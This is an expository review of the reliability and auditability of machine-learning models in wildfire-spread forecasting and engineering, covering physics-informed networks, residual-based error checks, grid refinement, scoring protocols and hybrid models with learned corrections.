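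FlamMap's *Limitations and Assumptions (technical documentation)*, which covers FARSITE, reports that the formula tended to predict too fast a spread in every type of fuel. Users can still make a simple correction by multiplying the predicted speed for each fuel by a factor estimated from observed fires. Like refitting the constant *k* in the cup example, this reduces the error without identifying its cause. The documentation warns that a factor estimated before a cold front may be wrong once the front arrives and the wind becomes more variable, which may be when firefighters are in most danger.

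FARSITE's documentation makes some failures predictable because it lists the program's assumptions and how each might fail. For example, the program cannot determine whether a fire will cross a creek or a cliff unless the map is detailed enough to show a path across. A trained network does not come with such a list, so its developers would have to find its weak points by testing.

### Burn-probability maps that disagree

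Planners also use simulators and machine learning to map burn probability, the chance that a fire will burn a given place. A disagreement between the two kinds of map may not be a reliable sign of error. *Contrasting patterns and interpretations* (Costa-Saura et al., 2023) mapped southern Italy with FlamMap, a simulator, and with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Although the inputs were mainly the same, the random forest gave a smoother map, while FlamMap showed medium or high probabilities only in some locations.

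Costa-Saura and colleagues suggest that the simulator's map more closely reflects how fires spread, while the random forest's may also reflect where fires occur for other reasons, such as social and economic conditions. Paulvannan Kanmani and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the two kinds of model estimate different things. If they are right, the maps could differ without either being wrong. A planner who finds a high value on only one map would need to learn whether fires spread to that place or people start them there, since a firebreak would do little to prevent ignitions.

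## Fire spread: neural networks with built-in wind and slope terms

Analysts had nothing to look up to learn why the Maui networks kept predicting fire in places that had stopped burning. In *Modular Deep Learning Mechanisms for Auditable Next-Day Wildfire Spread Prediction*, Esparza, Ayanzadeh and colleagues (2026) tried to give such networks parts that people can inspect, without making the forecasts worse. One part is biased toward the direction of the wind and the slope, and another retrieves similar past fires. The rest of each network is still a black box, and unlike FARSITE, neither part calculates how fast a fire moves.

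### A wind preference inside attention

In an attention step, a network updates its description of each map patch by taking a weighted average of the descriptions of other patches. It computes a score for every pair of patches, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1.

Esparza and colleagues add two terms to the score that patch *i* gives to patch *j*:

score = learned score + *λW*ᵢⱼ + *γS*ᵢⱼ

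*W*ᵢⱼ is positive if *j* is downwind of *i* and negative if it is upwind. *S*ᵢⱼ is positive if *j* is uphill of *i* and negative if it is downhill. The weights *λ* and *γ* start at zero, and training can strengthen the preference, leave it at zero or reverse it.

Suppose the wind blows east and a patch has one neighbour to the west and one to the east, with equal learned scores. If *W* is −1 for the western neighbour and +1 for the eastern one, and *λ* is 0.2, the eastern neighbour gets about 60% of the weight and the western one 40%. If *λ* is −0.2, the shares swap. Anyone with access to the network can read this preference directly.

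Attention works within small windows of the map, and Esparza and colleagues point out that softmax cancels the part of the term that depends on patch *i*. Attention from every patch in a window is therefore biased equally towards the window's downwind side. This is arguably backwards, because a patch catches fire from flames upwind of it, so the useful information should be upwind.

### What the terms did to the scores

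*Next Day Wildfire Spread* (2021) introduced the dataset used to train the networks. Its 18,545 samples each cover a 64 km by 64 km area of the United States, divided into 1 km cells. The networks predict the next day's fire map from the current one and from data on weather, terrain, vegetation, drought and population. Only about 1% of the cells contain fire.

Esparza and colleagues modified five existing networks in stages and trained each version three times from different random starting points. They first added a gate, which reduces the influence of weather and terrain far from the fire. They then added an attention stage to the four networks that had no attention, at first with *λ* and *γ* frozen at zero to separate the effect of the directional terms from the effect of a larger network. The table gives the average precision of each version.

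| Network | Unmodified | Gate | Gate and attention, terms frozen at zero | Gate, attention, wind and slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinUNETR | 0.334 | 0.358 | 0.359 | 0.364 |
| MK-UNet | 0.345 | 0.347 | 0.338 | 0.352 |
| CAFIM-CNN | 0.356 | 0.355 | 0.351 | 0.346 |
| U-Net | 0.346 | 0.352 | 0.344 | 0.346 |
| Autoencoder | 0.327 | 0.335 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

The wind and slope terms raised MK-UNet's score by 0.014 and changed the others by 0.005 or less. Adding attention had lowered the scores of all four networks that lacked it, and only MK-UNet more than recovered the loss. SwinUNETR, which already uses attention, improved most overall, but most of that gain came from the gate. Each score has a 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.04 wide, so most of these differences are too small to mean much.

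In another control, Esparza and colleagues replaced wind and elevation in SwinUNETR's terms with other inputs, including population density, which has no direction. Average precision was 0.3602 with population density in both terms and 0.3594 with wind and slope, and none of the substitutes differed significantly from wind and slope. Any accuracy the terms add therefore does not depend on their containing the wind. They prefer wind and slope because people can measure both in the field and check the terms against those measurements.

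### Where the term points and where the fire goes

To audit the terms, they then computed the wind term's preferred direction for each test sample and compared it with the wind direction in the input data. The two were within 45 degrees of each other in 98.3–98.6% of samples, depending on the network. They also compared the preferred direction with the movement of the fire's centre from one day to the next. These agreed within 45 degrees in only 28.6–29.0% of samples, against 25% expected by chance.

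The 98% pass rate is nearly guaranteed, because the wind term is computed from the same wind data as the check. It does confirm that training did not reverse the preference. If the wind data were wrong, as they probably were over Lahaina when the wind turned, the term would reproduce the error and still pass, much as the faulty thermometer in the cup example would pass a check on the equation residual. Because nearly all samples pass, the check can do little to separate good forecasts from bad ones.

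The low figure has several possible causes. Fires shrank in 39% of the dataset's samples, and a fire's centre can move because one side has gone out. The wind data are also coarse, with cells about 4 km wide and one value a day. An analyst who used the term to guess where the fire would go next would be right hardly more often than by chance, but this doesn't show that wind fails to drive fires.

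The term isn't the main influence on the forecast either. When Esparza and colleagues shuffled the current fire map between samples, F1 fell by 0.25, about ten times as much as for any other input. In *FireSenseNet*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence in their own network, the CAFIM-CNN in the table. Replacing the fire map with its average value lowered F1 by 0.21, whereas replacing wind speed with its average raised F1 by 0.001. They suggest that daily average wind speeds miss the gusts that push fires forward.

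Wind can matter more over shorter periods. Paulvannan Kanmani and colleagues, whose network predicts 12 hours ahead, found that hiding the weather data improved the ranking of cells overall but worsened it for cells three to five rings ahead of the front, where a fast run would take the fire. Their network also has an input that marks barriers such as water or bare ground. When they added barriers at random to the map of one Californian fire, the predicted spread increased. This test showed that the network's response to the input was physically wrong, even though the input's meaning is clear.

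A related study suggests that more accurate models can be less consistent with physics. Becker, Natel and Nowack (2026), in *Assessing and explaining temporal deep learning models for wildfire danger prediction*, predicted whether a large fire would start the next day at places around the Mediterranean. They listed 19 relationships between fires and their drivers that are expected from fire science. Two models made of decision trees matched 13 and 12 of these, while seven neural networks matched at most 11 but predicted fires more accurately. The gap in matches is small, and the models' relationships were inferred from post-hoc explanations, which can be wrong.

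### Past fires as evidence

The retrieval module describes each sample by nine numbers: two for the wind's direction, and one each for wind speed, fuel dryness, elevation, vegetation, drought, maximum temperature and the share of cells on fire. It searches 16,856 past samples for the three with the most similar numbers and averages their next-day fire maps. A small network turns this average into a correction, which it adds to the main network's forecast. An analyst can check whether the three past fires resemble the present one.

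The module doesn't shift or rotate the past maps to line up with the current fire, so it only loosely resembles the way an experienced firefighter reasons. The typical map has fire in 0.4% of its cells, about 16 out of 4,096, so the average contains a few dozen marked cells in places that have little to do with the current fire.

The correction raised average precision on all five networks, by 0.003 to 0.006, while F1 rose slightly on two and fell on three. To test whether the choice of past fires mattered, Esparza and colleagues reversed the wind direction in the query and left the trained networks unchanged, so the module retrieved fires that had burned under the opposite wind. Average precision fell on every network in every training run. On SwinUNETR it fell from 0.3673 to 0.3638, which eliminated the gain. They interpret this as a consistent sign that the correction is sensitive to the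 query, though the confidence intervals overlap.

Other results weaken the case for the retrieved fires. Reversing the wind slightly raised F1 on all five networks. When the SwinUNETR correction received randomly chosen past fires under the same training method, average precision was 0.3662, practically the same as with similar fires. One fixed average map gave 0.3658. The gain apparently comes from the extra correction network, whichever fires it receives. Reversing the wind may have hurt only because that network had adapted to the maps from the normal query.

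The retrieved fires resemble the actual next-day fire a little more than random ones do. The average overlap, measured as the fire cells shared by both maps divided by the fire cells in either map, was 0.086 for retrieved fires and 0.072 for random ones. When the queries came from the collection of past samples itself, the overlap rose to 0.326, probably because the collection includes other days of the same fires. The dataset has no dates or fire names that could be used to exclude them.

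An analyst who sees three similar fires beside a forecast will naturally take them as the reason for it. After a bad forecast, the analyst might blame a poorly matched fire and delete it from the collection, but the next forecast would hardly change. Esparza and colleagues did not test analysts, and they recommend trials to measure whether the displays help people recognise errors.

### A physics-informed network beside its plain twin

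*Interpretable Patch-Based Deep Learning for Wildfire Spread Prediction from Ensemble Simulations* (Lawenda, Krasicka and colleagues, 2026) compares four networks under one protocol. The networks had to predict the fire 30 minutes ahead, using data from 10,584 simulated fires in Catalonia. Because a simulator produced the fires, wind and fuel certainly influenced them. One network was small, plain and convolutional, and another was identical except for a training penalty based on wind. The other two, ResNet-50 and a transformer (a network built around attention), had already been trained on photographs.

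The plain and physics-informed networks scored 0.945 and 0.946 on a measure of correlation between predicted and true fire maps, where 1 is perfect. ResNet-50 scored 0.767 and the transformer 0.499. The physics-informed network showed no sign of erring differently from the plain one. Both relied most on the distance to the fire front, then on the current fire, and reversing the wind changed their predictions by nearly the same amount. Varying the penalty's weight from zero upwards made no significant difference. Maps of each network's errors would be more direct evidence, since models with equal scores can fail in different places.

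The penalty itself looks faulty. The equation that it is meant to enforce says that the fire moves with the wind:

∂*u*/∂*t* + *v*ₓ ∂*u*/∂*x* + *v*ᵧ ∂*u*/∂*y* = 0

Here *u* is the state of the fire and *v* is the wind. The penalty, as the paper writes it, squares only the last two terms. When a front moves exactly as the equation requires, those two terms cancel the first, so leaving out the first penalizes a correct prediction. Writing the physics as an equation lets a reader find this mistake with one line of algebra, but it was not apparent from the scores.

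Lawenda and colleagues used three methods to find out what the networks had learned. Saliency measures how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in an input, occlusion sets a whole input to zero, and perturbation changes the fuel and terrain along the fire's edge. The methods agreed only in part. Saliency and occlusion gave wind almost no importance, even though wind had driven the simulated fires. When the researchers rotated the wind, every network's prediction changed, and larger rotations changed it more. They concluded that the methods had understated wind's importance because wind is constant across each patch.

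They suggest that ResNet-50 may have done worse than the other convolutional networks because it ignored the distance to the fire front, but that explanation is doubtful. When they retrained the plain network without any distance inputs, its score fell only from 0.920 to 0.917. A more likely cause is a design that ResNet-50 shares with the even weaker transformer. Both squeeze eleven inputs into three channels and lack the connections that carry fine detail to the output.

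### How the scoring protocol changes the cost of readability

Esparza and colleagues conclude that accuracy and trustworthiness need not compete, but that depends on how accuracy is scored. Their target is all of the next day's fire, including cells that are already burning. Luo, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *U-Net with Hadamard Transform and DCT Latent Spaces for Next-day Wildfire Spread*, used a target for some tests that also includes the current day's fire, and treated cells with unknown status as unburnt. An autoencoder scored an F1 of 0.359 on the next day alone and 0.621 on both days, although Luo and colleagues had also changed how they prepared the data.

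Han and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the same architectures under both protocols. Their own network's score rose from 0.418 to 0.603 (44%), and the score of the weakest of the three they tested rose from 0.350 to 0.525 (50%).

In an invented example, twenty cells burn today and twenty burn tomorrow, with ten burning on both days. A network predicts twenty cells for tomorrow, twelve already burning and eight new. Six of the twelve and two of the eight are correct, so its F1 is 0.40. If the target also includes today's fire, the network can copy those cells from its input. It then predicts 28 cells, 22 of them correct, against a target of 30. Its F1 rises to 0.76, although its predictions of new fire are unchanged.

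Together, the gate, attention and directional terms changed F1 by at most 0.014 on any of Esparza and colleagues' networks, while the change of protocol shifted it by 0.19 for Han and colleagues' network. A claim that a readable part lowers F1 by one or two hundredths is therefore worthless if the two scores come from different protocols. A subtler difference is that Han and colleagues chose the cut-off between fire and no fire on the test data, which inflates a score, whereas Esparza and colleagues fixed theirs beforehand.

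Using one protocol for every model solves only part of the problem. If the target includes fire already burning, as it did for the Maui networks, a model can still score well by copying the current map, and a term meant to steer the spread can't raise or lower its score much. The small drop in performance that Esparza and colleagues report is real on their target, but it is weak evidence of how large the drop would be in predicting new growth.

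In *DailyWildfireCAN*, Ettahri, Abdelwahed and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts for 2,440 Canadian fires on a 90-metre grid, counting only newly burned cells. A forecast that repeats the current fire map therefore finds none of them. They tested a cellular automaton, a readable model in which fire passes from cell to cell with a probability that depends on wind, slope and vegetation. For fires in a year outside the training data, its average precision was 0.165, practically the same as the 0.164 for spreading the fire by one cell in every direction. A plain U-Net scored 0.285, so the automaton's average precision was about two fifths lower. When both the year and the region were outside the training data, the U-Net scored 0.175 and the automaton 0.145, only about a sixth lower.

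## Engineering: physics-informed networks that settle on a wrong solution

The physics-informed fire network had a miswritten penalty, so it is weak evidence of what happens when the equation is right. Engineering is a better test because engineers know the equations for heat, flow and stress well. A network given the correct equation can finish training with a low loss and still predict a field that is almost entirely wrong.

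### What engineers use surrogates for

An engineer comparing 10,000 shapes for a cooling fin, with each simulation taking an hour, would need more than a year to run them one after another. A surrogate model can estimate each result in a fraction of a second. *Physics-informed machine learning* (Doumèche, 2025) explains that such approximations are most useful when someone has to solve the same equation many times. *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations* (Qiu, Dahmen and Chen, 2026) lists design optimisation among these uses, along with estimating how uncertain inputs affect a result and inferring causes from measurements.

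Most surrogates learn from simulations run beforehand, but a physics-informed network can learn from the equation instead. The basic version represents a single solution. Given a place and a time, it returns, for example, the temperature there. It usually has to be retrained for a new flow speed. A neural operator is a network that learns a family of solutions and takes the speed, shape or material as an input.

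Training minimises a loss with three parts:

loss = data error + *λ*_b × boundary error + *λ*_r × (1/*N*) Σ *r*(*x*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ)²

The data error is the mean squared difference between the prediction and any measurements. The boundary error is the same quantity at the edges of the region and at the starting time. In the last part, *r* is the equation residual, evaluated at *N* chosen places and times called collocation points. If the equation, the conditions at the edges and the starting state are fully known, developers can leave out the data error.

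Developers choose the weights *λ*, and the choice can matter a great deal. In a heat-flow example from *Wrong Operator or Blind Design?* (Fock, 2026), the boundary terms have ten times the weight of the data but average over a tenth as many points, so each boundary point counts a hundred times as much as a measurement.

### The convection example

In this example, convection means that a steady flow carries a pattern along without changing its shape. The equation is the one behind the fire network's penalty, in one dimension and with flow speed *β*:

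∂*u*/∂*t* + *β* ∂*u*/∂*x* = 0

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, used a wave that starts as sin(*x*) on a loop of length 2π and moves at speed *β*, so the exact solution is sin(*x* − *βt*). They trained a small network at least ten times at each speed and averaged the errors relative to the size of the true solution.

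| Flow speed *β* | Error with ordinary training | Error with gradually increased speed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.0% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 89.7% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 5.3% |

With ordinary training, the network satisfied the boundary conditions but failed to reproduce the wave after a certain time. Krishnapriyan and colleagues attributed this to a loss that is hard to optimise. They plotted how the loss changed as they varied the trained network's parameters in the two directions where the loss curved most. The surface was smooth at a speed of 1 but became irregular at higher speeds. Changing the weight on the residual changed the error but did not eliminate it.

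Two remedies helped. The first, shown in the table, was to train the network at a low speed, then use its parameters as the starting point for a slightly higher speed, and so on up to the target. The same network then found a good solution, so it was already large enough. The second was to move forward in time, as conventional solvers do, by training on a short interval and using the final state as the starting condition for the next. On equations that combine a reaction with diffusion, the second remedy cut errors from 51–96% to 1–2.4%.

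### Later explanations of the same failure

*FP64 is All You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failure to rounding instead. Neural networks usually run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. At a speed of 50, a single-precision network had an average error of 69%, even though its loss was only 0.013. The program that adjusts the parameters stops when the changes become very small, and in single precision it stopped too early. In double precision, the same kind of network reached an error of 0.6%. Xu and colleagues also switched a failed network to double precision and continued training. The error fell steeply without the loss having to rise, which is good evidence that the network had not been trapped.

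*PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (Andersen and Matsubara, 2026) then showed that double precision is not enough. On a wave equation, a double-precision network that succeeded with 10,201 collocation points failed with 144. The residual of failed networks was small at the collocation points, where training enforced the equation, and large between them. Penalizing steep changes in the residual fixed the failure on the convection equation, even in single precision.

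They also found that they could tell this failure from slow optimisation by computing the loss on thousands of fresh random points. For convection, this loss stayed high while the training loss fell, which indicates overfitting. For the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how two phases of a material separate, both losses stalled together, and double precision solved the problem. The test doesn't require knowing the true solution, so an engineer could use it on a new design.

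Neither remedy covers every case. Morrow, Fu and colleagues (*Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning*, 2026) modelled the sound field around a probe vibrating at 475 kHz in molten metal. Five established network designs failed even with double precision and an improved optimiser, although an occasional run did better. A network with fewer layers reached errors of about 1%, helped by 136 pressure values from a conventional simulation. For the higher vibrations of a beam, the shallow design also needed double precision and the better optimiser. The comparison does not show whether Andersen and Matsubara's penalty would have made the other five designs work.

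Researchers have blamed the same failure on the shape of the loss, rounding, overfitting and network depth, and each team offered a repair that worked on its own problems. Having a correct equation that they could all read did not settle why the networks had missed its solution.

### Can the residual warn of an error?

The main claim for physics-informed networks is that anyone can detect a wrong prediction without knowing the true answer, by putting the prediction into the equation and computing the residual. If the residual is zero everywhere, the boundary and starting conditions hold, and the equation has only one solution, then the prediction is exact. In practice the residual is never exactly zero, so someone has to decide how small is small enough.

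Take the convection equation with a speed of 50, from time 0 to time 1, and suppose a network predicts

*û* = (1 − *t*) sin(*x* − 50*t*)

The prediction starts as the correct wave and fits the loop, but it fades to zero by the end. Putting it into the equation gives a residual of −sin(*x* − 50*t*), with a typical size of 0.7. That is 2% of the typical size of each of the equation's two terms in the true solution, which is 35. The prediction's error, however, is 58% over the whole run and 100% at the end. Convection carries errors along without shrinking them, so the error from a small residual can keep growing throughout the run.

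The training loss can even be zero for a wrong solution. Suppose the collocation points lie at 101 times, 0.01 apart, and the predicted wave vanishes abruptly between *t* = 0.01 and *t* = 0.02. The prediction still satisfies the equation at every collocation point, because a field that is zero everywhere also satisfies it. The training loss is therefore zero, but the error is almost 100%. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar counterexample, in which the loss is zero at more and more points but the prediction gets no closer to the true solution.

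Enough fresh random points can expose the gap. Each has a 1% chance of landing in it, so 100 points would all miss it 37% of the time, while 10,000 would put about 100 inside. A map of the residual at those points would also locate the fault better than a map of the error, because the residual is large only in the narrow band where the wave disappears, while the error extends over all later times.

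More points do not help if the residual omits part of the physics. Suppose a bar has one end at 0 degrees and the other at 100, and its right half conducts heat nine times as well as its left half. The same heat must flow through both halves, so the midpoint is at 90 degrees. A network that predicts a straight line from 0 to 100 puts the midpoint at 50. Inside each half, the equation requires only that the temperature follow a straight line, so the network's residual is zero at every point on either side of the join. Qiu and colleagues describe this problem for a plate with sixteen square inclusions of another material. To address it, their network also predicts the heat flow, in a form that forces the flow to match across each join.

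The worse of two networks can have the lower residual. Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, trained pairs of networks on equations that link two quantities, such as a temperature-like field and its slope. One network in each pair computed the second quantity from the first, so the link always held. The other predicted both separately, with a penalty if they disagreed. In 53 of 64 pairs, the network with the penalty had the lower residual but broke the link by more than the permitted amount.

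That count depends on the design of the test. Musah judged the networks by whether the link held, not by their distance from the true solution, and gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001. In a related swirling-flow problem, a weight of 1 removed the inversion because the penalised network then had the higher residual. But developers have to choose such weights, and they could not have told from the residual alone that 0.001 was too small.

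Musah recommends checking the link, the boundary values and an integral that must be zero for any valid field before comparing residuals. None of these checks requires the true answer, but one fault passed them all. Musah had added a term that pulled the network towards four expected vortices, and it took an experiment on the model to reveal the effect. Deleting the force that was supposed to drive the flow left about 95% of the vortex strength in place, so most of the pattern had come from the added term.

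### Error bounds derived from the residual

Mathematicians have a good reply to these examples: a residual can guarantee accuracy if one knows how the equation turns residuals into errors. For convection, the error *e* = *û* − *u* obeys the same equation, with the residual as a source:

∂*e*/∂*t* + *β* ∂*e*/∂*x* = *r*

The largest error at time *t* is therefore at most the largest starting error plus *t* times the largest residual. For the fading wave, the starting error is 0 and the largest residual is 1, so the bound at the end is 1, which equals the true error. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 requires a residual below 0.01 everywhere, which is one five-thousandth of the largest value of either term in the equation.

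Mukherjee and colleagues give the general form

largest error ≤ *C* × largest residual

with further terms when the boundary or starting values are not exact. The bound holds only if the equation has a unique solution and is stable, which means that a finite constant *C* exists. The largest residual must also cover the whole region and not only the sampled points. They obtain it with verification software, which computes a guaranteed limit on the network's output over every point in a region. Alternatively, developers can use sampled points and limit how steeply the network may vary between them.

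On five standard equations, including heat flow and elasticity, the guaranteed error bound was 1.3 to 2.2 times the measured error, which is tight enough to be useful. Four of the five networks were of a simple kind fitted by least squares, yet verifying the residual for one-dimensional heat flow still took 34 minutes. The bounds were much looser for an oscillator with abrupt changes in behaviour. At the most abrupt setting tested, one bound was about 190 times the measured error.

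The constant *C* can also grow quickly with time. *Mathematical Modeling of Cancer-Bacterial Therapy* (2026) derives a bound whose constant contains e^(*Λτ*), where *τ* is the length of the simulation. If *Λ* were 1 per day, a 30-day prediction would multiply the residual by about ten trillion, so the bound would be valid but too loose to be useful.

For nonlinear equations, the guarantee may hold only near the true solution. Qiu and colleagues prove such a local bound for rubber-like materials under large deformation, with a constant that depends on a stability property they checked numerically. An engineer who doesn't know whether the prediction is close to the true solution can't be sure the bound applies. The bound also covers the average error over the whole part, but a designer may care about the stress at one corner. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural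 Networks* (Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute error intervals for single points when the network works on a mesh. For linear problems, correcting the prediction by the computed error gives exactly the conventional solver's answer.

### The same check on a surrogate trained only on data

A surrogate trained only on simulations has no equation in its loss, but an engineer can still compute the residual of its output if it predicts the whole field and the equation is known. The check may even be more informative for this surrogate than for a physics-informed network, whose training reduces the residual at the collocation points whether or not the solution improves. This argument is based on how the two are trained, and it still needs to be tested by counting how many errors the residual catches in each.

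Engineers usually check a data-trained surrogate against simulations left out of its training, which measures the error directly but only for designs similar to the ones simulated. In *Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation* (2026), a physics-informed network reduced its residual almost to zero and still predicted a temperature field far from the exact one, while a network trained on data came much closer. However, the data-trained network had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on exact values, which an engineer would not have for a new problem.

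### Grid refinement in a conventional solver

A conventional solver works on a grid of cells, and its user can estimate the error by solving the problem again on finer grids. Suppose the computed peak stress in a bracket is 112 on a coarse grid, 103 with cells half as wide, and 100.75 with cells half as wide again. The change shrank from 9 to 2.25, a factor of four, so halving the cell width divides the error by about 2², and the solver has an observed order *p* of 2. If this continues, the remaining changes will add up to 2.25/(4 − 1) = 0.75, and the true value would be near 100.

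Engineers report this with a safety margin as the Grid Convergence Index:

GCI = 1.25 × |relative change| / (*s*^*p* − 1)

Here *s* is the ratio of the cell widths. The relative change is 2.25/100.75, so the index is 0.9%. The calculation uses only the solver's own results. Refining the grid can also show that something is wrong, because most solvers have a known theoretical order to compare with the measured one. Musah's first test problem for a reference solver conflicted with the solver's treatment of the boundary, and the errors grew slightly as the grid became finer. With a suitable test problem, the measured order was 1.99, compared with a theoretical order of 2.

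The method's estimate is unreliable until the grids are fine enough for the error to shrink at a steady rate, and it cannot show whether the equation being solved is the right one. Musah also had to run the test at a much higher viscosity than in the problem of interest, because the simple solution method did not converge at the lower viscosity. The test therefore verified the solver's formulas but not its performance in that regime.

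Physics-informed networks have no equally dependable procedure. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the networks' errors to optimisation, sampling and limited flexibility as well as overfitting. An engineer can add collocation points or neurons, but there is no known rate at which the error should fall, so two similar answers may both be wrong in the same way. In Xu and colleagues' test, 2,000 single-precision networks with different random starting parameters all failed on the convection equation.

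One cautious use of the residual is to guide a conventional solver. *Physics-Informed Residuals for Adaptive Mesh Refinement in Finite-Difference PDE Solvers* (2026) studies whether a network's residual can show where the solver needs smaller cells. A misleading residual could put the small cells in the wrong places, but the answer would still come from the solver, and the engineer could check it by refining the grid further.

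### Whether the networks are faster

Engineers might accept weaker checks in return for speed, but much of the evidence for large speedups is poor. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews articles that compare the speed of machine learning with that of a standard solver on equations related to fluid flow. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat the standard solver, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline.

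McGreivy and Hakim applied two rules for fair comparisons between machine-learning methods and conventional solvers. First, the methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time. Conventional solvers also run much faster on coarser grids, so without this rule the same solver could appear many times faster just because its grid was coarser. Second, the conventional solver must be efficient for the equation being solved. They gave articles the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure. When they reran ten of the results against stronger baselines, the conventional solver beat the machine-learning method in seven.

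McGreivy and Hakim left physics-informed networks out of the count because researchers already knew that these were slower than standard solvers, often by orders of magnitude, at computing a solution from a known equation and known conditions. An engineer who uses one for that task gives up both speed and grid refinement. The networks have had some success at inferring unknown quantities from scattered measurements, but McGreivy and Hakim report that the networks don't seem to outperform grid-based methods there either.

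The case for neural operators is stronger. Qiu and colleagues cite a later comparison which found that, even when the computation used for training is spread over many uses, neural operators are most competitive when users need only low to moderate accuracy. The engineer with 10,000 cooling fin shapes could use an operator to discard most of them, then run a conventional solver with grid refinement on the few that remain.

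## Engineering: hybrid models built on a wrong equation

The networks that missed the travelling wave at least had the right equation. Engineers often have equations that leave something out, such as turbulence or the way a metal's conductivity changes as it heats up. A hybrid model like the one in the cup example keeps such an equation and adds a learned correction:

prediction = equation + learned correction

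Gorpinich, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Data and Physics*, call the correction an "ignorance model". They started from a linear equation for heat flow in an iron plate and trained a network on the difference between the equation's predictions and those of a more realistic nonlinear simulation, which stood in for measurements. The network learned only the missing part, which is usually simpler than the whole behaviour and takes less data to learn.

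### Why engineers expect the correction to reveal faults

While the equation still describes a machine, the correction should stay small and steady. If a part cracks or wears, the equation fits less well and the correction grows. Gorpinich and colleagues note that engineers use hybrid models this way to monitor structures for damage.

*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviews 212 studies on detecting faults in equipment and predicting its remaining life. In one study, software adjusted the flow coefficients in a simulation of a fuel system's gear pump until the simulated pressures matched the measured ones. The further the coefficients and a few related quantities were from their values in a healthy pump, the more worn the pump was.

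In a monitor for lithium-ion batteries, by contrast, the correction learned the equation's ordinary errors in voltage and temperature from charging cycles without faults. The monitor adds this correction to the equation's predictions and raises an alarm if a large error remains. It could detect smaller faults than the equation alone because the ordinary errors no longer hid them. But if the correction kept training after a fault developed, it could learn the fault too, and the alarm would stop.

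### How a correction can hide a wrong equation

Suppose that an object moving through oil at *v* metres per second meets a drag force of 3*v* + 0.5*v*² newtons. An engineer has only the simpler equation *kv* and adds a flexible correction, which depends on *v*. Whatever value *k* takes, the model fits perfectly if the network learns

correction = (3 − *k*)*v* + 0.5*v*²

The table shows three such models, all trained on speeds from 0 to 2 metres per second. The last column assumes that the correction keeps its last value beyond that range, as a random forest's would.

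| *k* | Equation at 2 m/s | Correction at 2 m/s | Predicted force at 2 m/s | Predicted force at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | 10 | −2 | 8 | 48 |

The true force at 10 metres per second is 80 newtons, so all three models are badly wrong there, and the one with the true constant is not the most accurate. No measurement within the training range can distinguish them. Statisticians call a constant identifiable if only one value is consistent with the data, so *k* isn't identifiable here.

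This makes the correction a less reliable warning sign. Suppose wear raises the linear part of the drag from 3*v* to 4*v* and the engineer retrains the whole model. Training could raise *k* by 1 or change the correction instead, and the predictions would be equally good. An engineer who watches only *k* or only the correction could miss the wear. Holding *k* fixed solves this problem but requires a trustworthy value of *k* from another source.

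Developers of hybrid models know the problem well. *PE-MHL* (2026), which proposes a way of adding learned parts one at a time, states that the problem of keeping a network from distorting the physics "has not been fully solved", especially with noisy data. *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (2026) reports that earlier work on hybrid models that learn to generate data like those observed tried to keep the network from overpowering the physics, but that nobody had proved or measured whether the models were identifiable.

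### Making the correction as small as possible

An obvious remedy is to choose the *k* that leaves the least for the correction to do. If the training speeds are spread evenly from 0 to *V*, the average squared correction is smallest when

*k* = 3 + 0.375*V*

This gives 3.75 for speeds up to 2 metres per second and 4.5 for speeds up to 4. The constant now has a single value for each dataset, but that value includes part of the effect of the missing *v*² term, so it changes with the range of speeds tested.

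*Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (2020) tested this remedy on simulated chemicals that react and diffuse. When the equation left out the reaction, fitting it alone gave errors of 55.6% and 54.1% in the two diffusion constants. Adding the smallest possible correction cut these errors to 11.8% and 18.7%. The correction's size measured 43 for the incomplete equation and 0.000018 for the complete one. In this test, the correction was a very good sign that the equation was incomplete, but the constants were still too inaccurate to use as measurements.

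The remedy is less dependable when developers don't know the equation's form and have software assemble it from a list of candidate terms. According to *OrthoReg* (2026), the mathematical argument for penalising the correction's size then no longer holds, and the network can relearn terms that belong in the equation. *OrthoReg* instead directly penalises the overlap between the equation and the network's correction. On benchmark systems where the list of terms was incomplete, this recovered the equation better and improved predictions outside the training range.

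### Two criteria for an honest correction

Kuang and Lin (2024), in *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning*, argue that a powerful black box should not be able to conceal wrong physics. They propose two criteria. The first is that the correction must be unable to imitate the equation. The second is that the best-fitting hybrid model must have the same physical constants as the equation fitted alone. Mathematically, both require certain averages over time to be zero for a given test input, whatever values the constants *θ* and the network's parameters take:

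average of (correction × equation) = 0

average of (correction × ∂equation/∂*θ*) = 0

In the drag example the two conditions amount to the same thing, because the equation is *kv* and its derivative with respect to *k* is *v*. The correction has to average zero when multiplied by *v*. For speeds spread evenly from 0 to 2, a correction proportional to *v*² fails this condition, but one proportional to *v*² − 1.5*v* meets it. The only perfect fit is then

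3.75*v* + 0.5(*v*² − 1.5*v*)

The developer can fit *k* first and then the correction, without alternating between them. The first criterion also guarantees that the best-fitting correction is zero if the equation is right and there is no noise. A clearly nonzero correction therefore shows that the equation is wrong or incomplete.

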